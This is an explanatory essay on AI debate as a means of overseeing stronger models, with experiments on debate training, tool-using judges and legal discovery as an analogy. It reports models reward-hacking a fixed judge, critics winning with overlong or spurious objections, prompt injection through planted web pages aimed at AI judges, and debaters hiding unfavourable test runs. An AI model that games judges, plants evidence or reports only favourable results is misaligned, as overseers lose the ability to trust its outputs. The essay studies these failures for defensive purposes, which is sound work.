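Some critics also doubt that debate can help a judge who lacks the necessary concepts. In one thought experiment, a man travels back to 1800 and tries to persuade a stranger that he has just played Fortnite, an online video game, while an equally knowledgeable opponent denies it. The stranger has never heard of computers or the internet, and has no way to check an explanation of them. Defenders of debate reply that she doesn't need to understand them, because the debate follows a single line of argument and she only has to decide which side is more plausible on the one point it reaches.

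That might convince her that such a game could exist, but not that this man played it today. His opponent can accept everything he says about electricity and still claim that he spent the day reading. The question is then like the one about the covered coin, and better explanations won't help. He would need an exhibit, such as a recording of the game, that she has reason to think is genuine.

Debate has a better chance with general laws. Suppose an inventor has a box that he says will produce electricity forever. He plugs in a lamp, and it lights. An engineer tells their boss that this is impossible, but the boss knows no physics. Defenders of debate would have the engineer divide her objection into four claims:

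1. Nothing can create or destroy energy.
2. Electricity is a form of energy.
3. The box has no endless source of energy.
4. If the other three claims are true, the box can't run forever.

The inventor has to dispute at least one of these claims. If he disputes the first, the engineer divides it again, into the claims that scientists have tested the law many times, that the results support it, and that physicists overwhelmingly accept it. Eventually they should disagree about the result of an experiment that the boss can carry out, so she can settle the debate without understanding why the law holds.

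Critics answer that a few experiments can't establish a universal law for someone who lacks concepts such as entropy, so she would have to consider every type of machine separately. The inventor could also point to the sun, which has produced energy for as long as anyone can remember.

The defenders' method works if the boss accepts what a physics textbook says, much as a court takes judicial notice of a fact from a reliable reference book. It also works if she can open the box and find a battery. In both cases she relies on something besides the debaters' words. If the physics is too new for any textbook, and she can neither do an experiment nor look inside, she has only two conflicting assertions. More steps would help only if they led to something she already knew or could work out.

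The engineer must also be able to find the inventor's error. Defenders concede that the method fails if both debaters know that the box can't work but neither can find the error. Barnes was in that position with her two pipes. She knew the dishonest argument was wrong because perpetual motion is impossible, but she didn't know which part of it was wrong.

### Mathematics

A mathematical proof can serve as its own evidence, because anyone with enough skill can check each line without trusting the author. Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, so they concentrated on less precise reasoning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used mathematics to find out what happens when developers train a model through debate. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI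 judge replaces the human raters of RLHF.)

The experiment was meant to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. It used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. The model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout. Alone, the judge solved about 67% of the problems held back for evaluation. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

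One copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution that ended in a final answer. Another copy, Bob, wrote a critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remainder. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model with the same judge but no critic, and another with a program that compared each answer with the right one. Only that last version used the right answers for training. The peak accuracies were as follows:

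| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Program that knows the right answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between an ordinary AI judge and perfect marking. That is a gain of only about two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, both accuracy and the quality of the judge's decisions held up for much longer. This matters because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop there. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, the model learned to fool it sooner, but letting Alice answer the critique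 made up for this.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made some valid objections harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict the players in some way. They contrast their results with those of a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the model's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

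The length of the critique would not affect a judge who checked the mathematics, so this judge's verdict depended partly on the prose, even in a subject where the argument contains its own evidence. The experiment also provides little evidence about proofs beyond the judge's ability, since the judge could solve two-thirds of the problems by itself. And the judge ruled only on the final answer, so Alice could win with faulty reasoning that led to the right number.

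The following table compares debate designs by what the judge can check outside the debaters' statements, with the purely verbal designs at the bottom. The physics debates are not classed as purely verbal, because a note by Barnes and Christiano suggests that the debaters could quote Wikipedia.

| Design | What the judge can check | What she must decide for herself |
|---|---|---|
| Cat-or-dog game and handwritten digits | The pixels that debaters reveal | What the pixels are part of |
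| Stories that judges could skim (Parrish and colleagues) | The story itself, for a short time | Which passages matter |
| Hidden stories and articles (Michael, Khan, Kenton and colleagues) | Whether the quoted words are in the source | What the quotations prove |
| Questions about images (Kenton and colleagues) | The image | What it shows about the answer |
| Formal logic (Kenton and colleagues) | The premises listed in the question | Whether the conclusion follows |
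| Doubly-efficient debate | One disputed step, by asking the oracle | Almost nothing, if the oracle is reliable |
| Prover-estimator debate | The last subclaim, by asking a person | Almost nothing, if the person is reliable |
| Physics debates (Barnes and colleagues) | Apparently, quotations from Wikipedia | Which side is right about one small claim |
| Mathematics training (Kenton and colleagues) | **Nothing: purely verbal** | Whether the solution or the critique is right |
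| Mathematics, science and general knowledge with nothing hidden (Kenton and colleagues) | **Nothing: purely verbal** | Whether the arguments fit what she knows or can work out |
| Hidden stories without the quotation tool (Khan and colleagues) | **Nothing: purely verbal** | Which account of an unseen story to believe |
| The covered coin | **Nothing: purely verbal** | Which debater to believe, with nothing to go on |

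## Can tools check the claims debaters make?

A judge who can't follow an argument about a program may still be able to run the program in an interpreter. Proof checkers can verify proofs in formal mathematics, and a judge can search the web to answer questions about the world. Khan and colleagues, whose judges relied on verified quotes, expected debates in other fields to need other kinds of evidence. They suggested simulators for mathematical arguments and experimental data for physics, and thought such tools would help judges decide faster and more accurately.

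A tool produces checkable evidence only if neither debater controls it. If a debater says "I ran the tests and they passed", that is just another assertion. The judge has to run the tests herself, or trust the person or software that runs them for her.

### An input that breaks a program

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes a debate about a program that takes a whole number *n* and should print how many points on a grid somebody needs to block. The program sets *m* to 1, doubles *m* while it is smaller than *n*, and then prints four times *m*. A critic objected that the program fails when *n* is 0. The right answer then is 1, because only the centre of the grid needs blocking.

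If *n* is 0, the program never doubles *m*, so it prints 4. An interpreter would show this at once, but this debate had none. The critic wrongly told the judge that the program would print 0. The judge, a small language model, then invented a special rule for 0 in its table of test cases, listed the output as 1, and declared the program correct with 99% confidence.

Running the program would have corrected both of them. The critic misdescribed the output, but his objection still holds if the program prints anything other than 1, so the judge only needs him to supply the input to try.

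A failed run doesn't quite prove that the program is wrong. The judge must also know from the problem statement that *n* can be 0 and that the right answer is then 1. She is trusting whoever wrote the statement, along with the interpreter and the computer.

A successful run proves much less, because a program that handles a thousand inputs correctly can still fail on the next. If a capable critic tries to break the program and can't, the judge has some evidence that it works, but this evidence is weak for faults so rare that the critic probably wouldn't have found them.

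Running code can also get around some obfuscated arguments. When Alice falsely claimed that a huge number was prime, the judge could have run a quick primality test, and nobody would have needed to find the false step in Alice's argument.

### Judges who traced the code by hand

None of the judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* could run code. They saw the problem and the proposed solution, and checked by reasoning through them. Each debate went as follows:

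1. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution.
2. Another copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed that the solution was right.
3. The two exchanged arguments for two rounds.
4. A weaker model, the judge, decided whether the solution was right.

The critic was free to agree, and both sides could win. In open consultancy, the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

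The researchers used 976 problems from programming contests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC puzzle shows example grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The judge could at least compare a proposed rule with the examples.

Most of the solutions were right, so a judge who approved everything would have looked fairly accurate. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For the label "wrong", the F1 score is

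2*c* / (2*c* + *f* + *m*),

where *c* is the number of wrong solutions that the judge rejects, *f* is the number of right ones she rejects, and *m* is the number of wrong ones she misses. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for the label "right". If 80 of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves all 100, her accuracy is 80% but her macro-F1 is only 44%.

The table shows how many points higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge had checked something itself when it reached a correct verdict.

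| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

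The three large gains are statistically significant, although the two for puzzles are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles. The other two results are consistent with no effect, but also with a gain of a few points.

Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. With the Gemini models, these approvals fell from 18.3% of all verdicts to 8.3%. Approving a wrong solution is the more important kind of error in training, because a model rewarded for a wrong solution learns to produce more like it.

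The researchers conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's objections instead of summarizing them as testimony. Both conditions held in the three pairings that benefited and neither held in the other two, so the five pairings can't show whether either condition is enough alone. A language model, Claude Opus, produced the figures for checking by labeling the transcripts, and no human had verified its labels.

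In one success, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure of linked points, with a given total. The total is found by counting, for each point, that point and everything below it, then adding up the counts. Without a critic, the judge traced the problem's sample inputs, found no fault and approved the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with three points always has a total of at least 5, yet the program accepted totals of 3 and 4. The judge worked through the case of 3 for itself and rejected the program.

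The 14-point gain on code depends heavily on how well the judge does alone. The gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the same judge simpler instructions, to 3.3 when they used the larger Qwen model as judge, and to 1.9, which was no longer significant, when they did both. Debate scores stayed between 83% and 85%, while consultancy scores rose from 69% to 82%. Giving the judge an interpreter might also shrink the gain, because a judge who can run a program needs less help to find its faults. The critic would still be useful for suggesting inputs that the judge would not have thought to try.

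The critic's later speeches seem to have been unnecessary. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first assessment did about as well as those who read the whole debate, so the researchers suggest a shorter procedure with one answer, one critique and one verdict. They measured only verdicts, so the later speeches might still be useful in training.

An interpreter would also protect honest proposers. Critics rejected correct solutions in 3.0% to 10.7% of the debates about code, but in at most 1.7% of those about puzzles. One critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that reduces a counter, and reported an output of −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the faulty trace. Judges made this kind of mistake too. In another debate, both sides correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of a bug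 that did not exist. The researchers suspect that false traces are easy to believe because nobody is running the program.

### Proofs, web pages and measurements

A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, or from earlier results, by fixed rules. It gives the strongest guarantee of any tool here, because a proof covers every case at once instead of one input at a time. The judge has to trust the checker's code, but she doesn't have to trust the proof's author or understand the argument.

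The formal statement may still differ in meaning from the original question. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that subtracting 1 from some natural number leaves it unchanged. A debater could overlook a mismatch like this or dishonestly exploit it, so the judge, or someone she trusts, has to read the formal statement even if she never reads the proof.

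Checking only the final answer is easier but leaves the reasoning untested. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a trial debate about an inequality in which the proposer gave the right number but asserted without proof that a certain sequence was the best possible. The critic accepted the claim. The solution would have passed a comparison with the official answer, but a proof checker would have stopped at the unproved claim.

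Web retrieval works much like the quotation tool. If two debaters disagree about the highest safe dose of a drug, the judge can look up the current prescribing information. If one debater's figure matches, she knows that the page she found gave that figure when she looked. She still has to trust the publisher to have got it right and the search engine to have found the relevant page.

Retrieval is less reliable on the web than in a short story. Both debaters can read a whole story, so if neither can find a passage that supports an answer, there may well be none. Nobody can read the whole web, so a failed search might mean only that the debaters used the wrong search terms. Web pages, unlike the story, can also change during the debate. Software could save a copy of each page when a debater first cites it, which would show what the page contained but not whether it was accurate.

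Measurement can settle questions that arguments leave confused. In Barnes's debate about water squirting from two pipes, somebody could have used a tape measure to see how far the water went. But her argument assumed no friction, and real pipes have some, so a small difference between the jets would not have decided the matter. A measurement establishes what an instrument recorded under particular conditions. A judge who relies on it trusts the instrument, whoever set it up, and the claim that the conditions were similar enough to those in the question.

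A simulator avoids some of the expense of an experiment, but it computes what follows from its designers' assumptions. If the debaters disagree about one of those assumptions, the judge can't use the simulator to decide who is right.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

Many developers have built AI judges that use tools, usually to grade a single answer without a debate. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) classifies 34 of these judges, and the most common tools among them were running code and searching. Some judges always follow the same sequence of checks, while others search only if the evidence so far seems insufficient, or invent new tests as they go. For mathematics, MATH-VF translates informal reasoning into formal statements and checks them one at a time.

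Judges who can use tools are particularly useful when an AI agent claims to have done something. If an agent reports that it has corrected a database record, a judge with access to the database can check the record instead of relying on the report.

A few of the systems combine retrieval with argument. In AgentsCourt, models argue for the plaintiff and the defendant, and the system draws on a collection of legal documents before a model acting as judge decides. A fact-checking system in the survey builds one case for a claim and another against it, then uses the gap between its confidence in each to decide whether to look for more evidence. These designs can search for evidence on points raised in the arguments, which isn't possible with a fixed list of searches.

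You and colleagues compared five judges that carry out explicit checks with three that only reason about the text. All were small models, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters. The benchmarks ask which of two answers is better, and JudgeBench in particular uses pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The overall scores were as follows:

| Judges | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
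|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge, which can run code | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Four other judges with explicit checks | 52.0–87.6% | 50.2–66.9% | 44.8–51.9% |
| Three judges that only reason | 80.1–86.0% | 70.4–73.9% | 64.6–67.7% |

TIR-Judge did best on two benchmarks and about as well as the reasoning judges on the third. The other four judges with tools usually did worse than judges without them. The judges differ in their underlying models and training, so the table can't isolate the effect of a tool. The benchmarks also suit judges that only reason, because a careful reader can often choose between two answers without looking anything up. Even so, the results give reason not to assume that a judge with tools is more accurate.

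According to the survey, a check can go wrong if the judge tests a claim that doesn't matter, retrieves weak evidence or misreads what the tool returned. The verdict can then look well supported when it isn't. An opponent could point out that the judge tested the wrong thing, but this helps only if the judge then runs a better test. Some judges might not, since two of those in the debates about code checked less often after a critic had commented.

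### Narrowing a dispute to one point

Few disputes start in a form that a tool can settle, so someone has to find the part a tool could check. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked two models to do this together. They used 620 cases in which the models had independently given different answers to an expert-level question and exactly one was right. For up to five turns, each model read the other's argument, identified the "crux" (the premise or step behind their disagreement), and then kept its answer or adopted the other's. In the debates used for comparison, each model had to defend its original answer throughout.

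A weak judge, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then chose an answer. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Models consulted | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Both pairs | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by almost 13 points overall, mostly because of the second pair. With the first pair, the judges did slightly better when they read each model's separate case. A judge who always sided with the stronger model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, a little more often than the judges were with disagreement resolution, although a real judge might not know which model was stronger.

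The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, so judges rarely had to decide a narrowed point, and the experiment doesn't show that they are good at it. GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Since overall accuracy was 62.1%, roughly a third of the disputes must have ended with both models agreeing on a wrong answer. The paper doesn't mention any tools the judge could have used to test the crux or the agreed answer.

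Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than a stipulation in court, because models in disagreement resolution are told to cooperate. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models broadly follow instructions and reason reliably, so their results are little evidence about a model that is trying to deceive. The advantage over debate disappeared with more capable judges, who did about three points worse with disagreement resolution than with debate when they heard from GPT-4o and Claude.

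Looking for a crux could still help in an adversarial debate with tools. The two sides might agree that their dispute about a program depends entirely on what it prints when *n* is 0, and the judge could then run it. Neither would have to give up its answer before the result came back. This would work only if the debaters had found the real point of disagreement, and a dishonest debater would have good reason to steer the judge towards a test that the program passes.

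### Faulty tests, planted pages and questions no tool covers

The tests that decide whether a program is correct may be wrong. BigCodeBench is a widely used set of 1,140 Python tasks with tests for each. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes earlier debates on these tasks in which judges approved 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this increase to faults in the tasks and tests. One test required three files with the same name, which no file system allows in one folder. Both debaters wrote programs that gave the files different names, and the judge approved the programs, but they failed the test.

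The researchers then had several language models review every task. The models found at least one problem in 646 tasks, or 57%. They recorded 552 ambiguous instructions, 358 broken tests and 243 tests so weak that a trivial program could pass them. The models' judgments don't independently establish that a task is faulty, but they flagged nine of ten tasks with bugs that users had already reported publicly.

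Faulty tests can help either side in a debate. A critic can truthfully say that a good program will fail a broken test, and a proposer can truthfully say that a bad program passes a weak one. The judge has to know how the tests work before relying on them, much as a court asks about an expert's method before admitting their opinion. Letting the critic propose new inputs helps with weak tests, but when the instructions are ambiguous, both sides may be right about what the program does and still disagree about what it should do.

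A debater that can post online could plant evidence by publishing a false figure before the debate, then citing it or letting the judge find it. Several pages that repeat the figure would look like independent support even if they all came from one source. A page may also contain instructions aimed at a model acting as judge, such as an order to rule for one side. This is called prompt injection, and You and colleagues list it among the risks of giving judges access to search engines and other tools. They recommend strict limits on what those tools can do.

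The judge could accept only pages published before anybody asked the question, or only sources on a list that the debaters can't change. Either rule would make planting evidence harder, though a system might publish its pages long in advance. A list also requires the judge to trust whoever compiled it, and it may exclude the one obscure page that has the right answer.

Other questions are ambiguous, and a tool can't find the answer until someone decides what they mean. Michael and colleagues point out that in experiments, the judge has to guess which answer the question's author marked as correct. When a real user asks an ambiguous question, the right answer depends on the user's circumstances and aims. The researchers suggest letting debaters ask the user about these before committing to an answer, but worry that a debater could persuade the user to accept a framing that leads to an answer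 against the user's interests.

Suppose debaters are arguing about whether a program that ranks job applicants is fair. The judge can run it on a thousand applications and count how many people from each group it rejects. The debaters may accept the counts and still disagree about which differences between groups are unfair.

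## What does compelled disclosure do in court, and could AI debaters be bound by it?

A tool can check a claim only after somebody makes it. If a debater knows that a program fails in leap years and neither side brings up leap years, the judge's code interpreter won't help her. Courts have the same problem with documents that only one party has. American lawsuits address it through discovery, the stage in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions. According to *Discovery Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the purpose of discovery is to advance fact-finding and reduce surprise at trial without the cost of involving a judge.

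### What a party must hand over

In the lathe case, the warehouse log that the toolmaker relied on came from the factory, which denied receiving the lathes. Rule 26(a), reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, requires each side to name the witnesses and describe the documents that it may use to support its own case. The log supports the toolmaker's case, so the factory did not have to disclose it until the toolmaker asked.

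Rule 34 lets the toolmaker ask for, say, every record of goods scanned at the dock in March 2025. The factory normally has 30 days to respond, and if it objects, it must state whether it is holding anything back. A request can cover any unprivileged material relevant to either side's case, even if it would be inadmissible at trial, as long as the burden is proportionate to what is at stake. A court might allow a month of scanner logs but refuse ten years of the factory's email.

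The toolmaker can also take depositions under Rule 30, questioning people under oath before the trial. Each side can normally take ten, lasting up to seven hours each. The toolmaker can depose the factory itself, which must then choose someone to testify to the information it has or could reasonably obtain. This stops a company from sending an employee who can truthfully say they know nothing.

All of this relies on the factory to search its own files, and the toolmaker can't see what the factory missed. The rules therefore require a lawyer to sign the initial disclosures and certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that they are complete and correct. The usual penalty for failing to disclose a document on time is that the party can't use it at trial. This discourages a party from holding back a document to surprise its opponent, but it doesn't deter a party that wants the document to stay hidden.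 If a party disobeys an order to produce something, the court can treat the disputed fact as proved, or enter judgment against that party.

Suppose the factory lost the scanner data after the toolmaker had threatened to sue. Rule 37(e) applies if the factory should have kept the data, didn't take reasonable steps to do so, and nothing can replace it. If the loss hurts the toolmaker, the court may do what is necessary to repair the harm. The court must find that the factory meant to deprive the toolmaker of the data, and wasn't just careless, before it may presume that the data was unfavourable, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the case outright.

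Some relevant material stays secret, such as confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A party that claims this privilege must describe what it is withholding well enough for the other side to assess the claim. *Amendments to Federal Rules Effective December 1, 2025* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2025) lists changes to Rule 26, and the parties must now plan early for how they will describe withheld material. Rule 26 separately protects documents prepared for the lawsuit. A court can order a party to hand these over if the opponent badly needs them and can't get the equivalent elsewhere, but it must still protect the lawyers' own impressions and theories. The toolmaker can get the log but not the memo in which the factory's lawyer assesses how much the log hurts the factory's case.

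English civil courts require more disclosure at the outset. Standard disclosure under Part 31 of the Civil Procedure Rules covers documents that damage a party's own case or help an opponent's, so an English factory would have to list the log even if no one requested it. However, English lawyers don't routinely take depositions.

### Evidence that helps the accused

In criminal cases the most important disclosure duty falls on the prosecution, which usually has the police files. Maryland tried a man named Brady and his companion, Boblit, separately for a murder committed during a robbery. Brady admitted taking part but said Boblit had done the killing, and his lawyer asked the jury only to spare his life. Before the trial, the lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted the killing. Brady learned of it after he had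 been sentenced to death and had lost his appeal.

In *Brady v. Maryland* (Douglas, 1963), the Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process by suppressing favourable evidence that the accused has requested, if it is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Brady got a new trial only on his punishment, because the Court read Maryland law as making the suppressed confession inadmissible on the question of guilt. Justice White would have left any broad rule of criminal discovery to legislators and rule-makers.

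Later decisions dropped the need for a request and extended the duty to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness. But under *United States v. Bagley* (1985), evidence is material only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. The prosecutor therefore has to predict how much a document would help a defence he may know little about, in a trial he is trying to win.

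The English test is broader. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or assisting the defence. This duty did not protect the sub-postmasters whom the Post Office prosecuted over shortfalls shown in its Horizon accounting software. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of their convictions, partly because the Post Office had not disclosed what it knew about Horizon's faults.

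The National Registry of Exonerations tracks American cases in which officials later cleared someone of a crime. Its *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (2020) analysed the first 2,400, and its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 2024. Levy (2026), in *April 29; National Registry*, quotes the 2025 counts of misconduct from the Registry's latest report. The total for 2025 comes from an earlier post on the same blog, signed HL (2026).

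| Exonerations | Number | Official misconduct | Concealed evidence favourable to the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2,400 | 2,400 | 54% | 44% |
| During 2024 | 147 | 71% | 65% |
| During 2025 | 97 | 72% | 57% |

The Registry revises its figures for recent years as it finds more cases, and its total for 2024 had risen to 158 a year later. The Amsterdam News (2020) reports that in 80% of the concealment cases in the 2020 study, officials had hidden evidence that undermined a prosecution witness. One such witness had identified the accused as a murderer but told his own brother that he never saw the killing.

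These percentages don't measure how often prosecutors hide evidence in general, a limit that the ABA Journal says the Registry stressed. They could overstate the rate, because proof of concealment often frees prisoners and such cases are therefore probably overrepresented among exonerations. They could also understate it, because successful concealment goes uncounted. Samuel Gross, the 2020 study's lead author, told the UCI School of Social Ecology that the great majority of wrongful convictions never come to light. Sandra Hemme had spent more than 43 years in a Missouri prison before the state dropped its case against her in 2024, following the discovery of evidence that the prosecution hadn't disclosed when she pleaded guilty.

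Some states have responded with open-file laws, which give the defence most of the prosecution's file without asking the prosecutor to pick out what matters. North Carolina adopted one for felonies in 2004. Texas followed in 2013 with a law named after Michael Morton, who had spent almost 25 years in prison for his wife's murder. The prosecution had not disclosed that his three-year-old son had seen the attack and said his father wasn't there.

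*Two Models of Pre-Plea Discovery in Criminal Cases* (Jenia Turner and Allison Redlich, 2016) surveyed lawyers in North Carolina, which had an open-file discovery law, and in Virginia, which did not. Lawyers in North Carolina reported that the defence received more evidence before pleading. *The Fragile Promise of Open-File Discovery* (Ben Grunwald, 2017) examined court data from North Carolina and Texas and found little sign of the effects on charges, pleas and sentences that supporters had predicted. Neither study measured wrongful convictions, which the laws were mainly meant to prevent.

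One explanation is that disclosure works only if somebody reads the file. *Neglected Discovery* (2024), by Turner, Ronald Wright and Michael Braun, used records from digital evidence systems in Texas and found that defence lawyers never opened any of the electronic evidence in a substantial number of felony cases. A lawyer who does read it can change the outcome. In the 2006 rape case against three Duke University lacrosse players, a defence lawyer worked through almost 2,000 pages of a laboratory's raw data and discovered that the laboratory had found DNA from several other men but left this out of its report.

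### Can silence do the work of compulsion?

Economists have shown that, under some conditions, nobody needs to compel disclosure. Suppose an arbitrator has to set the price of a used van at her best estimate of its quality, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller has an inspection report that gives the exact figure. He can withhold the report but can't forge it.

If the arbitrator knows that the seller has a report, he gains nothing by withholding it. A seller whose van scores 100 will show the report, so the arbitrator can infer that a silent seller's van scored below 100. A seller with a score of 99 then does better to show his report than to let her assume the average of all scores below 100. The same reasoning applies to 98 and so on down the scale, until she assumes that any seller who stays silent has the lowest score. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each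 published versions of this argument in 1981, and economists call it unravelling.

The arbitrator has to know what the seller wants and what he could have shown her, and she has to draw the sceptical conclusion when he withholds something. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a less sophisticated decision maker can still reach the right answer if she hears from informed parties whose interests conflict.

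Real people are often not sceptical enough of what others withhold. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Players usually disclosed good numbers but often withheld bad ones, and the other players thought the hidden numbers were better than they were.

Even a perfectly sceptical arbitrator has trouble if the seller might have no report. Ronald Dye (1985) analysed this problem for companies that may or may not have news to announce. In the van example, suppose there is an even chance that the seller has a report, and he can't prove it if he doesn't. Let *t* be the price the arbitrator sets when he shows her nothing. A seller with a report will show it if the score is above *t* and hide it if the score is below.

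Imagine 200 sellers. A hundred have no report, and their vans average 50. The other hundred have reports with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, so *t* of them score below *t* and stay silent, and their vans average *t*/2. The price for silence must equal the average quality of all the silent sellers' vans:

(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) / (100 + *t*) = *t*.

This simplifies to *t*² + 200*t* − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is *t* = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41.4. Sellers therefore hide every score below about 41. A van worth 10 sells for 41, and an honest seller with no report also gets 41 for a van worth 50 on average.

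More generally, if the seller has a report with probability *q*, the threshold is

100*s* / (1 + *s*), where *s* = √(1 − *q*).

It falls to 24 when *q* is 90% and to 9 when *q* is 99%. So a rule that only establishes what a party has can bring out much of what the party would otherwise hide. For instance, a party that must list the documents it is withholding can't pretend they don't exist.

The buyer, who wants a low price, might also be allowed to speak, and he may have a copy of the report. If he and the seller always either both have it or both lack it, one of them will gain from showing any score other than exactly 50, so the arbitrator sees every report that exists. If each has a 50% chance of having it, independently of the other, at least one of them has it 75% of the time, but the arbitrator sees it only 50% of the time, because 25% of the time only the side it hurts has a copy.

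If the seller has the report 90% of the time and the buyer still has it half the time, the arbitrator should set the price at about 31 instead of 50 when neither produces it. She should lean against the party that is more likely to be hiding something. Hyun Song Shin analysed this way of allocating the burden of proof in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994). In a 1998 model, he found that an arbitrator does better by hearing two opposed parties than by investigating alone, even if she would be as well informed on average as they are.

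### Two debaters with one source

Most AI debates about a hidden text resemble the case in which the seller and the buyer both have the report. Both debaters can read the whole story and quote from it, and any passage that hurts one helps the other, so nobody has to compel disclosure. In human consultancies, by contrast, hidden evidence played a part in 52% of judges' mistakes.

Michael and colleagues compare their debates with adversarial litigation and list critics' objections to litigation. Advocates differ in skill and know different tricks. American prosecutors have more money than the defence, better access to the crime scene, and the cooperation of the police and forensic laboratories. Advocates can keep evidence secret until the trial to catch an opponent unprepared, which critics call "trial by ambush". Trials are also so expensive that many defendants accept a plea bargain instead.

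AI debate can avoid some of this. If the same model argues both sides, neither side has a better advocate, and long debates between models cost far less than long trials. The sides may still be unequal, because one answer may be harder to support with short quotations, as Kovařík and Carey's unfair questions show. Michael and colleagues also leave open whether weighing two opposing versions of the facts leads to the truth.

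The timing of a debate can also allow a form of ambush. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the two sides wrote their opening statements at the same time, so neither could answer the other until the second round. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after the first round. In another 8%, the judge changed her mind and stopped at once, before anyone could respond to her new reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring an extra round in both situations. Debaters could also exchange their quotations before either side argues, which would be closer to discovery in a lawsuit.

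The van example suggests that a judge can treat a debater's silence as a concession only if she is fairly sure the debater would have found a contrary passage had there been one. GPT-4 often missed useful passages, so its silence was weak evidence that none existed. Michael and colleagues note that, in the worst case, a judge could rule only for a side that has proved its own answer. This is safer, but it means the judge can't infer anything from an opponent's silence. Michael and colleagues expect that inference to become more reliable as debaters improve and judges learn how skilled they are.

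Two copies of one model may miss the same passage, and a duty to disclose can't reveal what neither has noticed. Even when debaters share a source, one may privately run a test that the other doesn't think of, or reach a conclusion that it never mentions.

### A record of searches and tests

Debaters that use tools can choose to report only the results that help them. Suppose a test's result varies from run to run, and a faulty program passes one time in four. A debater that runs the test ten times will get at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, and can truthfully tell the judge that the program passed. If the judge reruns the test once, she will probably see the program fail, but the debater could say that she was unlucky.

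The software that runs the debate can prevent this by recording every search, test and file a debater opens, and giving the record to the opponent. Such a duty would be easier to enforce than discovery, because the debater has no files of its own to search and can't delete an entry. No one would have to decide whether the debater lost a record on purpose. The judge would only need to see the entries the opponent pointed out.

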